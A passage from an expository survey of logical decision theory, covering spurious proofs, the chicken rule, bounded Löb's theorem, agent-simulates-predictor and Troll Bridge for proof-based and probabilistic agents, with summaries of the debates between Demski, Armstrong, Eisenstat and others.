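So the first search never finds the spurious proof. By the same reasoning, the agent handles Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

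The second search is needed even though PA is sound, because soundness does not exclude spurious proofs. If a program stops after finitely many steps, the complete record of its run can be turned into a PA proof of which action it takes. From there PA can prove anything about the other actions. An agent with a limited search always stops, so it cannot make spurious proofs impossible, but it can make sure that they are too long for it to find. The second search does this by applying the chicken rule to every proof shorter than 10^L.

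The same defence would stop the planted proof. X implies that the utility of action 2 is at most 5, but the code of U gives 10, so X quickly yields a proof that the agent does not take action 2. An agent that searched a little further before acting on X would find that proof and take action 2. The supplier could then no longer get a proof of X from Löb's theorem.

A commenter thought that searching for proofs up to length L+1 would work as well as searching up to 10^L. Nesov objected that two proofs assigning different utilities to the same action might then have lengths L and L+10, a difference that hardly makes the shorter one more natural. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice, but he preferred 10^L, partly for reassurance and partly because it makes results about the agent easier to prove.

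According to Slepnev, the agent fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than genuine ones. If the longest proof from the first search has 100 characters, the second search misses a genuine proof only if it is longer than about 10^100 characters. Proofs that long are possible in principle, because a short program can run for more than 10^100 steps, and there may be no shorter proof of its result than following the run. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a universe that defeats the agent this way, but he had not found one. He also accepted that the agent might succeed with one version of U and fail with an equivalent program, since proof length depends on how U is written.

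### The same idea in 2023

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor who did not know of this work proposed nearly the same agent as a solution to spurious counterfactuals. Rosser's trick, which refines Gödel's proof by using a sentence that compares the lengths of its own proofs and refutations, inspired the proposal. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of the resulting utility. If it finds a proof that it will not take the action, it takes that action.

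Suppose the shortest proof of what action s leads to has n characters. Then PA has no proof of length n or less that the agent does not take s, because the agent would find that proof and take s, making its conclusion false. The agent therefore can't have reached its first conclusion about s by proving "I will not take s" and then using the contradiction to derive whatever it likes. The post suggests extending the search to n + 100 characters for a wider margin, which is much closer to the L+1 of the earlier discussion than to 10^L.

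The contributor claimed only this. Because "spurious counterfactual" is a somewhat vague term, the result excludes only one way of reaching a bad conclusion. It does not rule out a misleading proof that takes a shorter route.

In the comments, Nesov identified the idea as the chicken rule, which had protected proof-based agents since 2011, and added that the version in provability logic doesn't need the rule. The contributor acknowledged this at the top of the post but left it up for its presentation. The contributor had preferred a limited search because it avoids giving an agent an oracle for questions that its formal theory cannot decide, which seemed "a bit 'cheating'". Nesov replied that a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length also makes the oracle unnecessary.

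### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem in its ordinary form does not apply to an agent with a limited proof search. Suppose an agent presses a button if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it will do so. PA can show that if such a proof exists, the agent presses the button. Löb's theorem requires PA to show this for proofs of every length, which it cannot do because the agent never reaches proofs longer than k. The ordinary theorem therefore leaves open whether spurious proofs occur only when the search is unlimited.

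Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The formal theory may be PA with binary numerals and abbreviations added to keep its proofs short.

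The proof follows the ordinary one but also counts characters. It uses a second length g(k), much smaller than f(k) but much larger than the number of digits in k.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can verify that proof, at the cost of some more characters, and combine the pieces into a proof of p(k). For large k the result still fits within f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by the theorem's assumption. This establishes ψ(k) for every large k.
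3. Step 2 is one general proof, and its length does not depend on k. Applying it to a particular k mainly means writing out the digits of k. For large k, the resulting proof of ψ(k) fits within g(k) characters.
4. So ψ(k) is true and has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer PA's verification of a proof is than the proof itself. Critch expects it to be longer by at most a constant factor in a well-designed system. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

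Critch applies the theorem to FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When two copies play each other and k is large, both find the proof and cooperate. Each gets 2, instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. It may seem that both searches would run out, since each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

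In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch left open whether infinite resources caused such results. After proving the theorem, he concluded in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that they did not, and he suspected that the same behaviour could appear in reasoning systems other than formal logic.

Critch's theorem also covers the agent that took the $5 bill under the first-proof rule. Suppose that agent has a limit of k characters per search, and there is a proof, slightly shorter than k, that it takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" then has a proof within the limit, so the agent assigns $0 to the $10 bill and takes the $5. By the theorem, the agent takes the $5 for every k above some threshold, so a longer search does not help.

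The maximising rule does better with the same limit. By the earlier soundness argument, an agent that follows it takes the $10 as soon as k is large enough for the proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10.

### When more proving power costs money

In some problems an agent loses money because its proof search is too long. The best-known case is "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010, distilling it from examples that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* presented it to a wider audience a year later. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent, so it reasons only from how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has.

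The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the million is in the large box. It then treats the contents as settled and two-boxes, since that gets it $1,000 more either way. The predictor can work out that this kind of agent will two-box, so it leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. A less powerful agent, unable to simulate the predictor, could have one-boxed and received $1,000,000.

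*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which the agent follows the maximising rule. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the large box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. One party reasons in PA and can search all proofs. The other reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only proofs up to some length N. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound.

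| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | all proofs in PA | proofs in ZFC up to length N |
| Agent searches | proofs in ZFC up to length N | all proofs in PA |
| Agent's choice | one-box | two-box |
| Large box | $1,000,000 | empty |
| Agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove which action the agent takes. ZFC has a short proof of this and of the claim that whatever PA proves about the agent is true. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will be right, and hence that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

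In the second case, it is the predictor's search that PA can follow to the end.

1. If the large box is full, PA proves it. The agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and two-boxes.
2. If the large box is empty, PA proves that too. The agent finds no proof of $1,001,000 or $1,000,000 for either action, but it finds one that two-boxing yields $1,000. It two-boxes again.
3. Both arguments are short in ZFC. The predictor therefore proves that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty.

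The maximising rule cannot repair this, because PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. A commenter on the post found this worrying but granted that two-boxing might be defensible for an agent whose theory cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, removes the predictor's length limit. The predictor has an oracle for ZFC, and the agent has a more powerful oracle for PA plus extra true axioms. The agent still two-boxes and the box is empty, so the loss does not depend on the predictor running out of time.

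Fallenstein's optimality theorem does not cover this problem, which is not provably fair because the predictor rewards one-boxing only when it can prove that the agent will one-box. One reader of Slepnev's post argued that the set-up gives the predictor an unfair advantage, because the predictor may assume that the agent's theory is consistent, while the agent cannot assume the same about the predictor's theory without making both theories inconsistent. Another pointed out that the original statement does not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. In the formal version, the predictor then leaves the box empty, and the agent still loses.

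The agent can recover the money by stopping its search early enough that the predictor can follow its whole run. It can then prove "if I one-box, the predictor finds a proof that I do", which makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000, and it never simulates the predictor. Nesov tried to build this into the agent with a variant of the chicken rule. The agent two-boxes if, within the first M steps of its search, it proves outright that the predictor expects it to one-box. This is meant to prevent a short proof of the prediction while still letting the agent prove that the prediction will match its choice. Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then just expect two-boxing. Nesov answered a similar doubt by saying that the agent decides before it has taken enough steps to simulate the predictor.

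The remaining difficulty is who sets the limit. One commenter hoped that the agent could set it itself, by proving that any decision based on a proof longer than N earns only $1,000 and then ignoring such proofs. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that did this automatically when needed, but that his own formalisation did not.

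## Why the maximising rule refuses to cross Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent following the maximising rule can reject the better action because it has proved that this action ends in disaster. In the five-and-ten problem, PA always proves the true value of the $10 bill, so a spurious proof of a lower value does no harm. In Troll Bridge, the true value of the better action depends on whether PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent may have a proof of the bad value and no proof of the good one.

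In the story, an agent wants to cross a river and can take a bridge or a worse route through the water. A troll under the bridge will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The formal problem replaces the dumb reason with an inconsistency in PA, the theory in which the agent reasons. Crossing the bridge has utility +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, and staying off the bridge has utility 0.

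```
U():
    if A() is "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        otherwise: return +10
    if A() is "stay": return 0
```

The usual reference is *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019). Demski credits all the results in it to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the story of the troll came from Benson-Tilsen.

PA is consistent, so crossing really would pay +10. A program that returned "cross" without any reasoning would collect it. The agent in question follows the maximising rule and tries crossing before staying:

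```
A():
    if PA proves "A()=cross implies U()=10": return cross
    if PA proves "A()=stay implies U()=10":  return stay
    if PA proves "A()=cross implies U()=0":  return cross
    otherwise: return stay
```

The last line needs no further check, because PA always proves that staying yields 0.

### The proof that crossing leads to disaster

Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". PA can prove X as follows.

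1. Suppose that X is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to the agent's code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
4. Either value contradicts the −10 in X. Since PA proves two different utilities for crossing, it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then proves every implication about crossing, including "crossing yields 10".
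6. PA can verify that proof, and it can read in the first line of the code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
7. By steps 4 and 6, PA is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
8. Steps 2 to 7 show that if the agent crosses, the utility is −10. This is X, and it rests only on the supposition in step 1. So PA has proved □X → X.
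9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent therefore stays and gets 0. The maximising rule guarantees this utility because it is the highest that PA proves for either action. If the agent crossed, X would make the utility −10, which U returns only if PA is inconsistent.

*Troll Bridge* infers the inconsistency of PA directly from the two provable utilities. A commenter asked how this followed and then supplied steps 5 and 6. Two provable utilities for an action normally imply only that the agent does not take it. Here they also imply that PA is inconsistent, because if crossing provably yields +10, it is also provable that the agent crosses.

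Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, found a more serious gap. The original proof applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. If it were, one could suppose □B → B in PA for any sentence B, apply the theorem, and conclude B, so PA would prove (□B → B) → B. When B is ⊥, this formula is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. The version above avoids the gap because step 8 discharges the supposition of crossing before step 9 applies the theorem.

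The method of stages confirms the result.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | true | false | false | false |
| □(crossing → +10) | true | false | false | false |
| □(staying → +10) | true | true | false | false |
| □(crossing → 0) | true | false | false | false |
| The agent's choice | cross | stay | stay | stay |
| Utility | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

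The agent crosses only at stage 0, where □⊥ holds and the bridge explodes. "Crossing yields −10" is therefore true at every stage, so PA proves it. PA does not prove "Crossing yields +10", because that is false at stage 0.

In the five-and-ten problem, taking the worse bill at stage 0 did no harm because the bills keep their values at every stage, but in Troll Bridge the value of crossing changes after stage 0.

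The sizes of the payoffs make no difference, because the rule uses only their order. The agent would still not cross if it lost only a millionth of a point in the explosion and gained a million points from a safe crossing.

### Fallenstein's version

Fallenstein had described a similar problem before the troll appeared. Crossing leads to the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent does not cross, in which case it leads to the worst. Staying leads to the middle outcome. With a1 for crossing and a2 for staying, the three outcomes are:

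- best: a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1
- middle: a2
- worst: a1 ∧ □¬a1

(The published formula for the worst outcome has a stray negation sign before the box, which would make it identical to the formula for the best.)

An agent that crosses cannot get the worst outcome, because PA would have to prove that the agent does not cross, and PA proves nothing false. Yet modal UDT does not cross. The proof again uses Löb's theorem, but it is shorter than the one for Troll Bridge.

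1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to the worst outcome, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Staying provably leads to the middle outcome, so the agent's search goes no lower than that. The agent can have crossed only because PA proves that crossing leads to the best outcome or the middle one.
3. PA therefore proves two different outcomes for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
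4. By the rules of the problem, the agent then gets the worst outcome.

So if PA proves that crossing leads to the worst outcome, then crossing does lead to the worst outcome. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to the worst outcome. The proof does not have to show that PA is inconsistent, because Step 3 already reaches the condition that triggers the worst outcome.

Fallenstein was most concerned that an observer would miss the failure. The problem passes the test for being fully informative, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and rules out neither action. An observer who applies this test will therefore conclude that the agent chose as well as it could. The earlier problem about PA's consistency failed the test, which gave the observer some warning.

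### Eisenstat's version

Eisenstat's version appears in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He built it to refute a conjecture that proof lengths could identify genuine counterfactuals. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Fallenstein pointed to a second counterexample.

In Eisenstat's problem, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. It can skip the rest of the maximising rule's search because the value of action 2 is already known. The problem is Troll Bridge with different numbers, but Eisenstat proves the result with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of Löb's theorem.

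1. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0".
2. T proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0.
3. T also proves that the agent's search succeeded, since the agent takes action 1 only in that case. So, according to T, PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
4. PA can verify its own proof and read the agent's code, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. T's extra axiom is then already a theorem of PA, and T is consistent if PA is.
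5. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent.
6. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, which means that it proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

T correctly implies that PA is consistent, but falsely implies that the search succeeded and that PA proves the agent takes action 1. The real agent's search fails, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

The same thing happens to an agent that looks only at proofs up to length n. The argument still works, and Eisenstat puts the length of the resulting proof on the order of log n. PA can then also prove that action 1 yields 10, by following the agent's whole run and deducing that it does not take action 1. But every such proof is longer than n, because the agent would have taken action 1 if it had found a shorter one.

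### How much depends on what the agent tries first

Armstrong suspected that the Troll Bridge argument depended too much on the details of the agent's code. He first proposed changing the last line from "stay" to "cross". In a calculation by stages that is not part of the discussion, the new agent crosses from stage 2 onwards and gets +10.

However, this change abandons the maximising rule. In the original last line, the agent acts on the proof that staying yields 0, so the line is not an arbitrary default. The altered agent ignores that proof and takes an action for which PA proves no utility.

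Demski answered that it would be worrying if the quality of the agent's reasoning depended on its last line. He suggested changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches its last line, but said he had not checked the proof for this version.

PA proves in stages that crossing yields −10, as Demski expected. But the altered agent crosses anyway and gets −10, so its prediction is correct and its mistake is ignoring that prediction. The adapted problem is therefore a poor example of an agent that wrongly expects disaster.

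Armstrong's next proposal was closer to the maximising rule. The agent goes through the utilities from highest to lowest, tries every action at each one, and uses a default only if it finds no proof at all. He thought the Löbian proof would fail for this agent and the order of the actions would not matter. Demski replied that the proof still worked, and Armstrong agreed.

The order does matter. Suppose the agent tries staying before crossing:

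1. If PA proves that staying yields 10, stay.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that crossing yields 10, cross.
3. Otherwise, stay, because staying provably yields 0.

At stage 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the agent stays. At stage 1 it can no longer prove that staying yields 10, because it stayed at stage 0 and got 0. It can still prove that crossing yields 10, because that held vacuously at stage 0, so it crosses. Since □⊥ is false at stage 1, it gets 10. The same happens at every later stage, so this agent does cross.

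The two agents differ in what they would do if PA were inconsistent. PA would then prove everything, so each agent would take whichever action it tried first. An agent that tries crossing first would cross. PA can prove this, and it also proves that this agent crosses if and only if □⊥. An agent that tries staying first would stay, so it crosses if and only if ¬□⊥. That agent can prove "if I cross, PA is consistent", and from this it proves that crossing yields +10.

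Demski's reply to Armstrong sketched an argument meant to cover any order. The argument assumes that the agent crosses and that PA proves that crossing yields −10. PA then proves that the agent does not cross. PA also proves that a proof of not crossing would make the agent cross, unless staying provably yielded 10 as well, which would require a proof that the agent crosses. The argument concludes that PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not.

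If the agent tries staying first, this reasoning shows only that PA proves "PA proves that the agent crosses". This has one more □ than the argument needs, so it leads to □□⊥ instead of □⊥. The two sentences differ at stage 1, where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. The agent first crosses safely at this stage.

An earlier version of Eisenstat's counterexample has the same problem. Its agent uses an explicit chicken rule and checks the safe action first. Evaluated stage by stage, that agent takes the risky action and gets 10. The agent in Eisenstat's published version looks only for a proof about the risky action, so order is not an issue.

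### Adapting the troll to either order

Although Demski's own adaptation works badly, a small change to the troll stops both agents from crossing. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if □□⊥ is true, meaning that PA proves its own inconsistency. Because PA is sound, □□⊥ is false, and crossing would in fact still yield +10. Fallenstein's condition also works in both orders. All three problems in the table use Troll Bridge's payoffs.

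| The bridge explodes if | Tried first | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent (□⊥) | crossing | cross, −10 | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | 0 |
| PA is inconsistent (□⊥) | staying | stay, 0 | cross, +10 | cross, +10 | +10 |
| PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥) | crossing | cross, −10 | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | 0 |
| PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥) | staying | stay, 0 | cross, −10 | stay, 0 | 0 |
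| PA proves that the agent does not cross | crossing | cross, −10 | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | 0 |
| PA proves that the agent does not cross | staying | stay, 0 | cross, −10 | stay, 0 | 0 |

In every row where the agent receives 0, it crosses at exactly one early stage and gets −10 there. PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10, even though the bridge is actually safe.

Armstrong was therefore right that the result depends on the agent's code, since in the original problem the order of two actions decides whether the agent gets 0 or 10. Demski was also right that this does not fix the rule, because making every agent try the safe action first would protect it from one troll but not from a slightly different one.

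Adding axioms helps with some of these bridges. If the troll checks only □⊥ or □□⊥, the agent's action appears in the problem only outside boxes, so the problem is provably fair. The troll does not examine how the agent decides, despite the story about dumb reasons. Fallenstein's optimality theorem therefore applies, and a strong enough consistency axiom gets the agent across. If the agent tries crossing first, ¬□⊥ is enough for the original bridge. But with this axiom, the agent still refuses to cross the bridge that explodes if □□⊥, and for every such axiom there is a bridge that the agent refuses to cross.

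Fallenstein's version is not provably fair, because two agents can both cross at stage 1 and get different outcomes if only one of them also crossed at stage 0. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a helpful axiom, and whether one exists again depends on the order in which the agent tries the actions. An agent that tries crossing first will cross if given the axiom ¬□⊥, but one that tries staying first refuses with every consistency axiom in the series. Each stronger axiom only postpones the stage at which the agent first crosses, and PA still proves at that stage that the agent does not cross.

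### Whether the agent reasons badly

Demski does not object to the decision not to cross. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, which an agent that acts only on proofs cannot know. If an agent had no proof about crossing and cautiously took the guaranteed 0, few people would call it irrational.

He objects to the agent's reasons for refusing to cross. The agent is certain that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be uncertain about what would happen. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, but whether PA is consistent is a fact of arithmetic that crossing cannot change.

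Eisenstat locates the error in the step where the proof supposes that the agent takes the risky action and infers that its search for a proof must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step reasons from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but it is not what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took the action.

Eisenstat compares this with causal reasoning in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. To predict what an intervention on a variable would do, one cuts the links from its causes and follows only its effects. He says that logic has no good equivalent of this cut. He adds that even someone unsure what the risky action would lead to should be surprised by a theory that is certain of the less intuitive answer.

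One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. In the commenter's version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that, so the bridge would blow up and it is better not to cross. Demski accepted this as a fair summary of the proof and conceded that the reasoning was not obviously pathological.

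He nevertheless thought that an agent should not normally evaluate an action by reasoning "I would have to be insane to do this". His example is a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, concludes that the sacrifice would fail, and so rejects a winning move.

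The commenter replied that such caution can be sensible, since a player whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were bad, has reason to avoid risky sacrifices. Demski agreed and narrowed his complaint to circular cases, in which the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and those would follow only because the player had made a bad move.

That leaves open whether the Troll Bridge proof is circular in this way. Its use of Löb's theorem makes it look circular, but the agent also has an independent reason to distrust a decision to cross, because it knows it can never properly prove that crossing is safe. Demski said he could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent was more like the sensible player than the circular one. He based his argument on agents that use probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk.

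The commenter also doubted that the agent treats PA's consistency as something it controls, and asked whether an agent that jumps off a roof exactly when it can falsely prove that jumping is wise chooses whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski answered that he was describing the agent's behaviour, not its opinions. The agent picks its action based on what the action implies, including about PA, so it acts as if it could choose whether PA is consistent.

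A commenter offered another defence, accepting that the agent controls PA's consistency but denying that this is strange. If PA described a rolling ball, and the ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense everything controls PA's consistency. Demski replied that PA can rule out the contradictory ball without first proving itself consistent, because it proves that nothing is both true and false. The commenter was not persuaded. From the outside, it is correct that if a program with this code crosses, PA is inconsistent, so the agent is right about what kind of agent it is.

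A further comment explains how both sides can be partly right. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, because crossing is evidence about the agent's reasoning. The agent is still deciding, so it needs to know what crossing would cause, and it should not use the observer's inference to work that out. Demski agreed.

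The agent that tries staying first supports this diagnosis. It gets +10, but it knows no more about PA's consistency than the agent that stays. It proves that crossing would show PA to be consistent and counts this in favour of crossing. This is the same inference from the action to the state of PA, but here it happens to favour the better action.

### The comparison with Smoking Lesion

Smoking Lesion is an older example from philosophy of an agent that confuses evidence with effects. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because abstaining does not remove the lesion. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores each action by the expected utility given that the agent takes it. It recommends abstaining, because smokers are more likely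 to have the lesion.

Demski sets out how the two problems correspond.

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible internal fault | a lesion | an inconsistency in the agent's logic |
| Action the fault leads to | smoking | crossing |
| Harm the fault causes | cancer | the troll blows up the bridge |
| Why the agent refuses | smoking is evidence of the lesion | a Löbian proof that crossing leads to disaster |

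In both cases the refusal seems misguided, because it cannot remove the fault. Demski attributes the similarity to how EDT and proof-based decision theory evaluate an action. Both add the action to what the agent knows and then work out what the world would be like, as if the agent had observed it.

He has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he is dissatisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up. He has also defended EDT at length against similar objections, but he says those defences work for the chess player and not for Troll Bridge.

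The correspondence depends on an inconsistent agent crossing the bridge, which happens only if the agent tries crossing first. If it tries staying first, the problem is like a version of Smoking Lesion in which the lesion puts people off smoking. Smoking would then be a sign of good health, and EDT would recommend it. EDT's choice in Smoking Lesion therefore also depends on which action the lesion favours, even though the choice never affects the lesion.

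Forbidding the agent to infer anything from its action except the action's physical effects would let it cross the bridge, but it would then lose the million in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. The proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 uses only the fact that the predictor and the agent run the same program, and it works whatever that program contains. The proof that crossing yields −10 uses the contents of the agent's code to infer why the agent crossed. To get the million and also cross the bridge, the agent must be allowed the first kind of inference but not the second.

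Another commenter gave an example in which such a ban might also exclude sound reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly if PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe, and it should cross. Here too the agent infers something about its proof search from its action, but the conclusion is correct. Someone pointed out in reply that the agent doesn't need that inference in this case. Because of how the bridge is defined, PA proves that if the bridge is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the bridge is safe, without mentioning the agent.

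## Troll Bridge for agents that use probabilities

An agent that acts only on proofs has a reason not to cross the bridge, since it cannot prove that crossing is safe. An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need a proof and can cross if the risk looks small enough. Yet Demski's *Troll Bridge* includes a version of the problem in which these agents also refuse to cross.

### Actions of probability zero

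These agents follow evidential decision theory, which gives an action a the score

E(U | a) = the sum, over every utility u, of u × P(U=u and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will not take a, then P(a) is 0 and the score is undefined. This is how spurious proofs become a problem again for agents that use probabilities.

Benson-Tilsen explains that an agent can end up in this position if it knows enough about its own probabilities. It may then be able to deduce its expected utilities, and from them which actions it will not take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that deduces that the $10 bill scores higher becomes certain that it will not take the $5 bill, so it no longer has a defined score for the $5 bill.

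The obvious repair is to restate the chicken rule so that the agent takes action a at once if P(a) is 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may achieve less than the original rule. In a framework that Christiano and colleagues developed for agents with beliefs about their own probabilities, the rule may guarantee the action only an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The agent could then divide by P(a), but the result would depend on an infinitesimal part of its beliefs.

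### The agent, the troll and the proof

Demski's agent applies the restated rule before it compares expected utilities.

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0: return cross
    if P(stay) = 0:  return stay
    return the action with the higher expected utility (if tied, stay)
```

The troll now treats the chicken rule as the "dumb reason" for crossing.

```
U():
    if A() is "cross":
        if A crossed because P(cross) = 0: return -10
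        otherwise: return +10
    if A() is "stay": return 0
```

Demski assumes that the agent's probabilities respect logic, meaning that the agent assigns probability 0 to every statement PA refutes. Let X again be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves X. The agent is then certain of X, so if P(cross) is above 0, the expected utility of crossing is −10. The expected utility of staying is 0.
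2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, either P(cross) was 0 or crossing had the higher expected utility. Step 1 rules out the second possibility.
3. The agent therefore crossed because P(cross) was 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
4. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays.

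The method of stages confirms this if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the statements that PA refutes. Then P(cross) is 0 if and only if PA proves that the agent does not cross, which is the condition in Fallenstein's version of the problem.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(cross) = 0 | true | false | false |
| P(stay) = 0 | true | true | false |
| PA proves that crossing yields −10 | true | true | true |
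| The agent's choice | cross | stay | stay |
| Utility | −10 | 0 | 0 |

As in Fallenstein's version, checking the actions in the other order doesn't help.

Changing how the agent breaks ties makes no difference either. Demski suggests that if the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll should also blow up the bridge in that case. This change seems unnecessary because the proof compares −10 with 0, which is not a tie.

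The proof depends on the exact meaning of "respects logic". As Demski notes in the comments, one could instead require the agent to give probability 1 to everything PA proves. The two definitions agree if PA is consistent, but this cannot be assumed within PA. If PA were inconsistent, it would refute every statement, so under the first definition P(cross) would be 0 and the agent would cross for the reason the troll punishes. Under the second definition, crossing and staying would both have probability 1, so neither chicken clause would apply and the proof would need a further assumption about what the agent does.

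### What weighing the risk would recommend

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* expected an agent that was confident, but not certain, of its own consistency to cross because the expected utility was positive, which would be a good reason. Demski agreed that the agent seems to need to do this.

Let q be the probability that the agent is crossing for the bad reason, given that it crosses, and let L be the loss if the bridge explodes. An agent weighing the risk would calculate:

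expected utility of crossing = 10 × (1 − q) − L × q

The agent should cross if q is less than 10 / (10 + L). If L is 10, it should cross when q is below one half. If L is 0.000001, it should cross unless the chance of a safe crossing is less than about one in ten million.

| q | Expected utility if the loss is 10 | Expected utility if the loss is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 | about 9.9 |
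| 0.5 | 0 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | −8 | about 1 |
| 0.999 | −9.98 | about 0.01 |
| 1 | −10 | −0.000001 |

The last row always applies to Demski's agent. Since the agent is certain of X, it is certain that if it crosses, it crosses for the bad reason. It therefore gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

The agent may still think the chicken rule is very unlikely to apply. Suppose it gives this a probability of 0.001. Because it rules out crossing for any other reason, its probability of crossing is also 0.001, so q is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1. If it gave the chicken rule a probability of one in a billion, q would still be 1.

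The agent's uncertainty should make crossing a reasonable gamble, but it has no effect on the decision. Demski thinks this makes the probabilistic case worse than the logical one. He called the probabilistic agent's reasoning "absolutely circular" because the agent has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Exploration means forcing an agent to try each action occasionally, so an agent that explores could find out whether the bridge holds. Like the random slips Dmytry proposed, exploration seems to solve the five-and-ten problem. But Demski argues that it is closely related to the chicken rule, connecting the two through a series of small changes.

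| Rule | When the agent takes action a regardless of its expected utility |
|---|---|
| Original chicken rule | PA proves that the agent will not take a |
| Probabilistic chicken rule | P(a) = 0 |
| Epsilon-chicken | P(a) is less than a small number ε |
| Epsilon-exploration | a random process selects a, with probability ε |

The first two rules are equivalent if the agent's probabilities respect logic and are positive for everything PA does not refute. Epsilon-chicken extends the rule to unlikely actions because an agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes, so its estimates for them may be poor. It also makes the agent's own behaviour hard for it to predict, since the agent does something else whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do. Epsilon-exploration gets the same unpredictability from an outside source of randomness.

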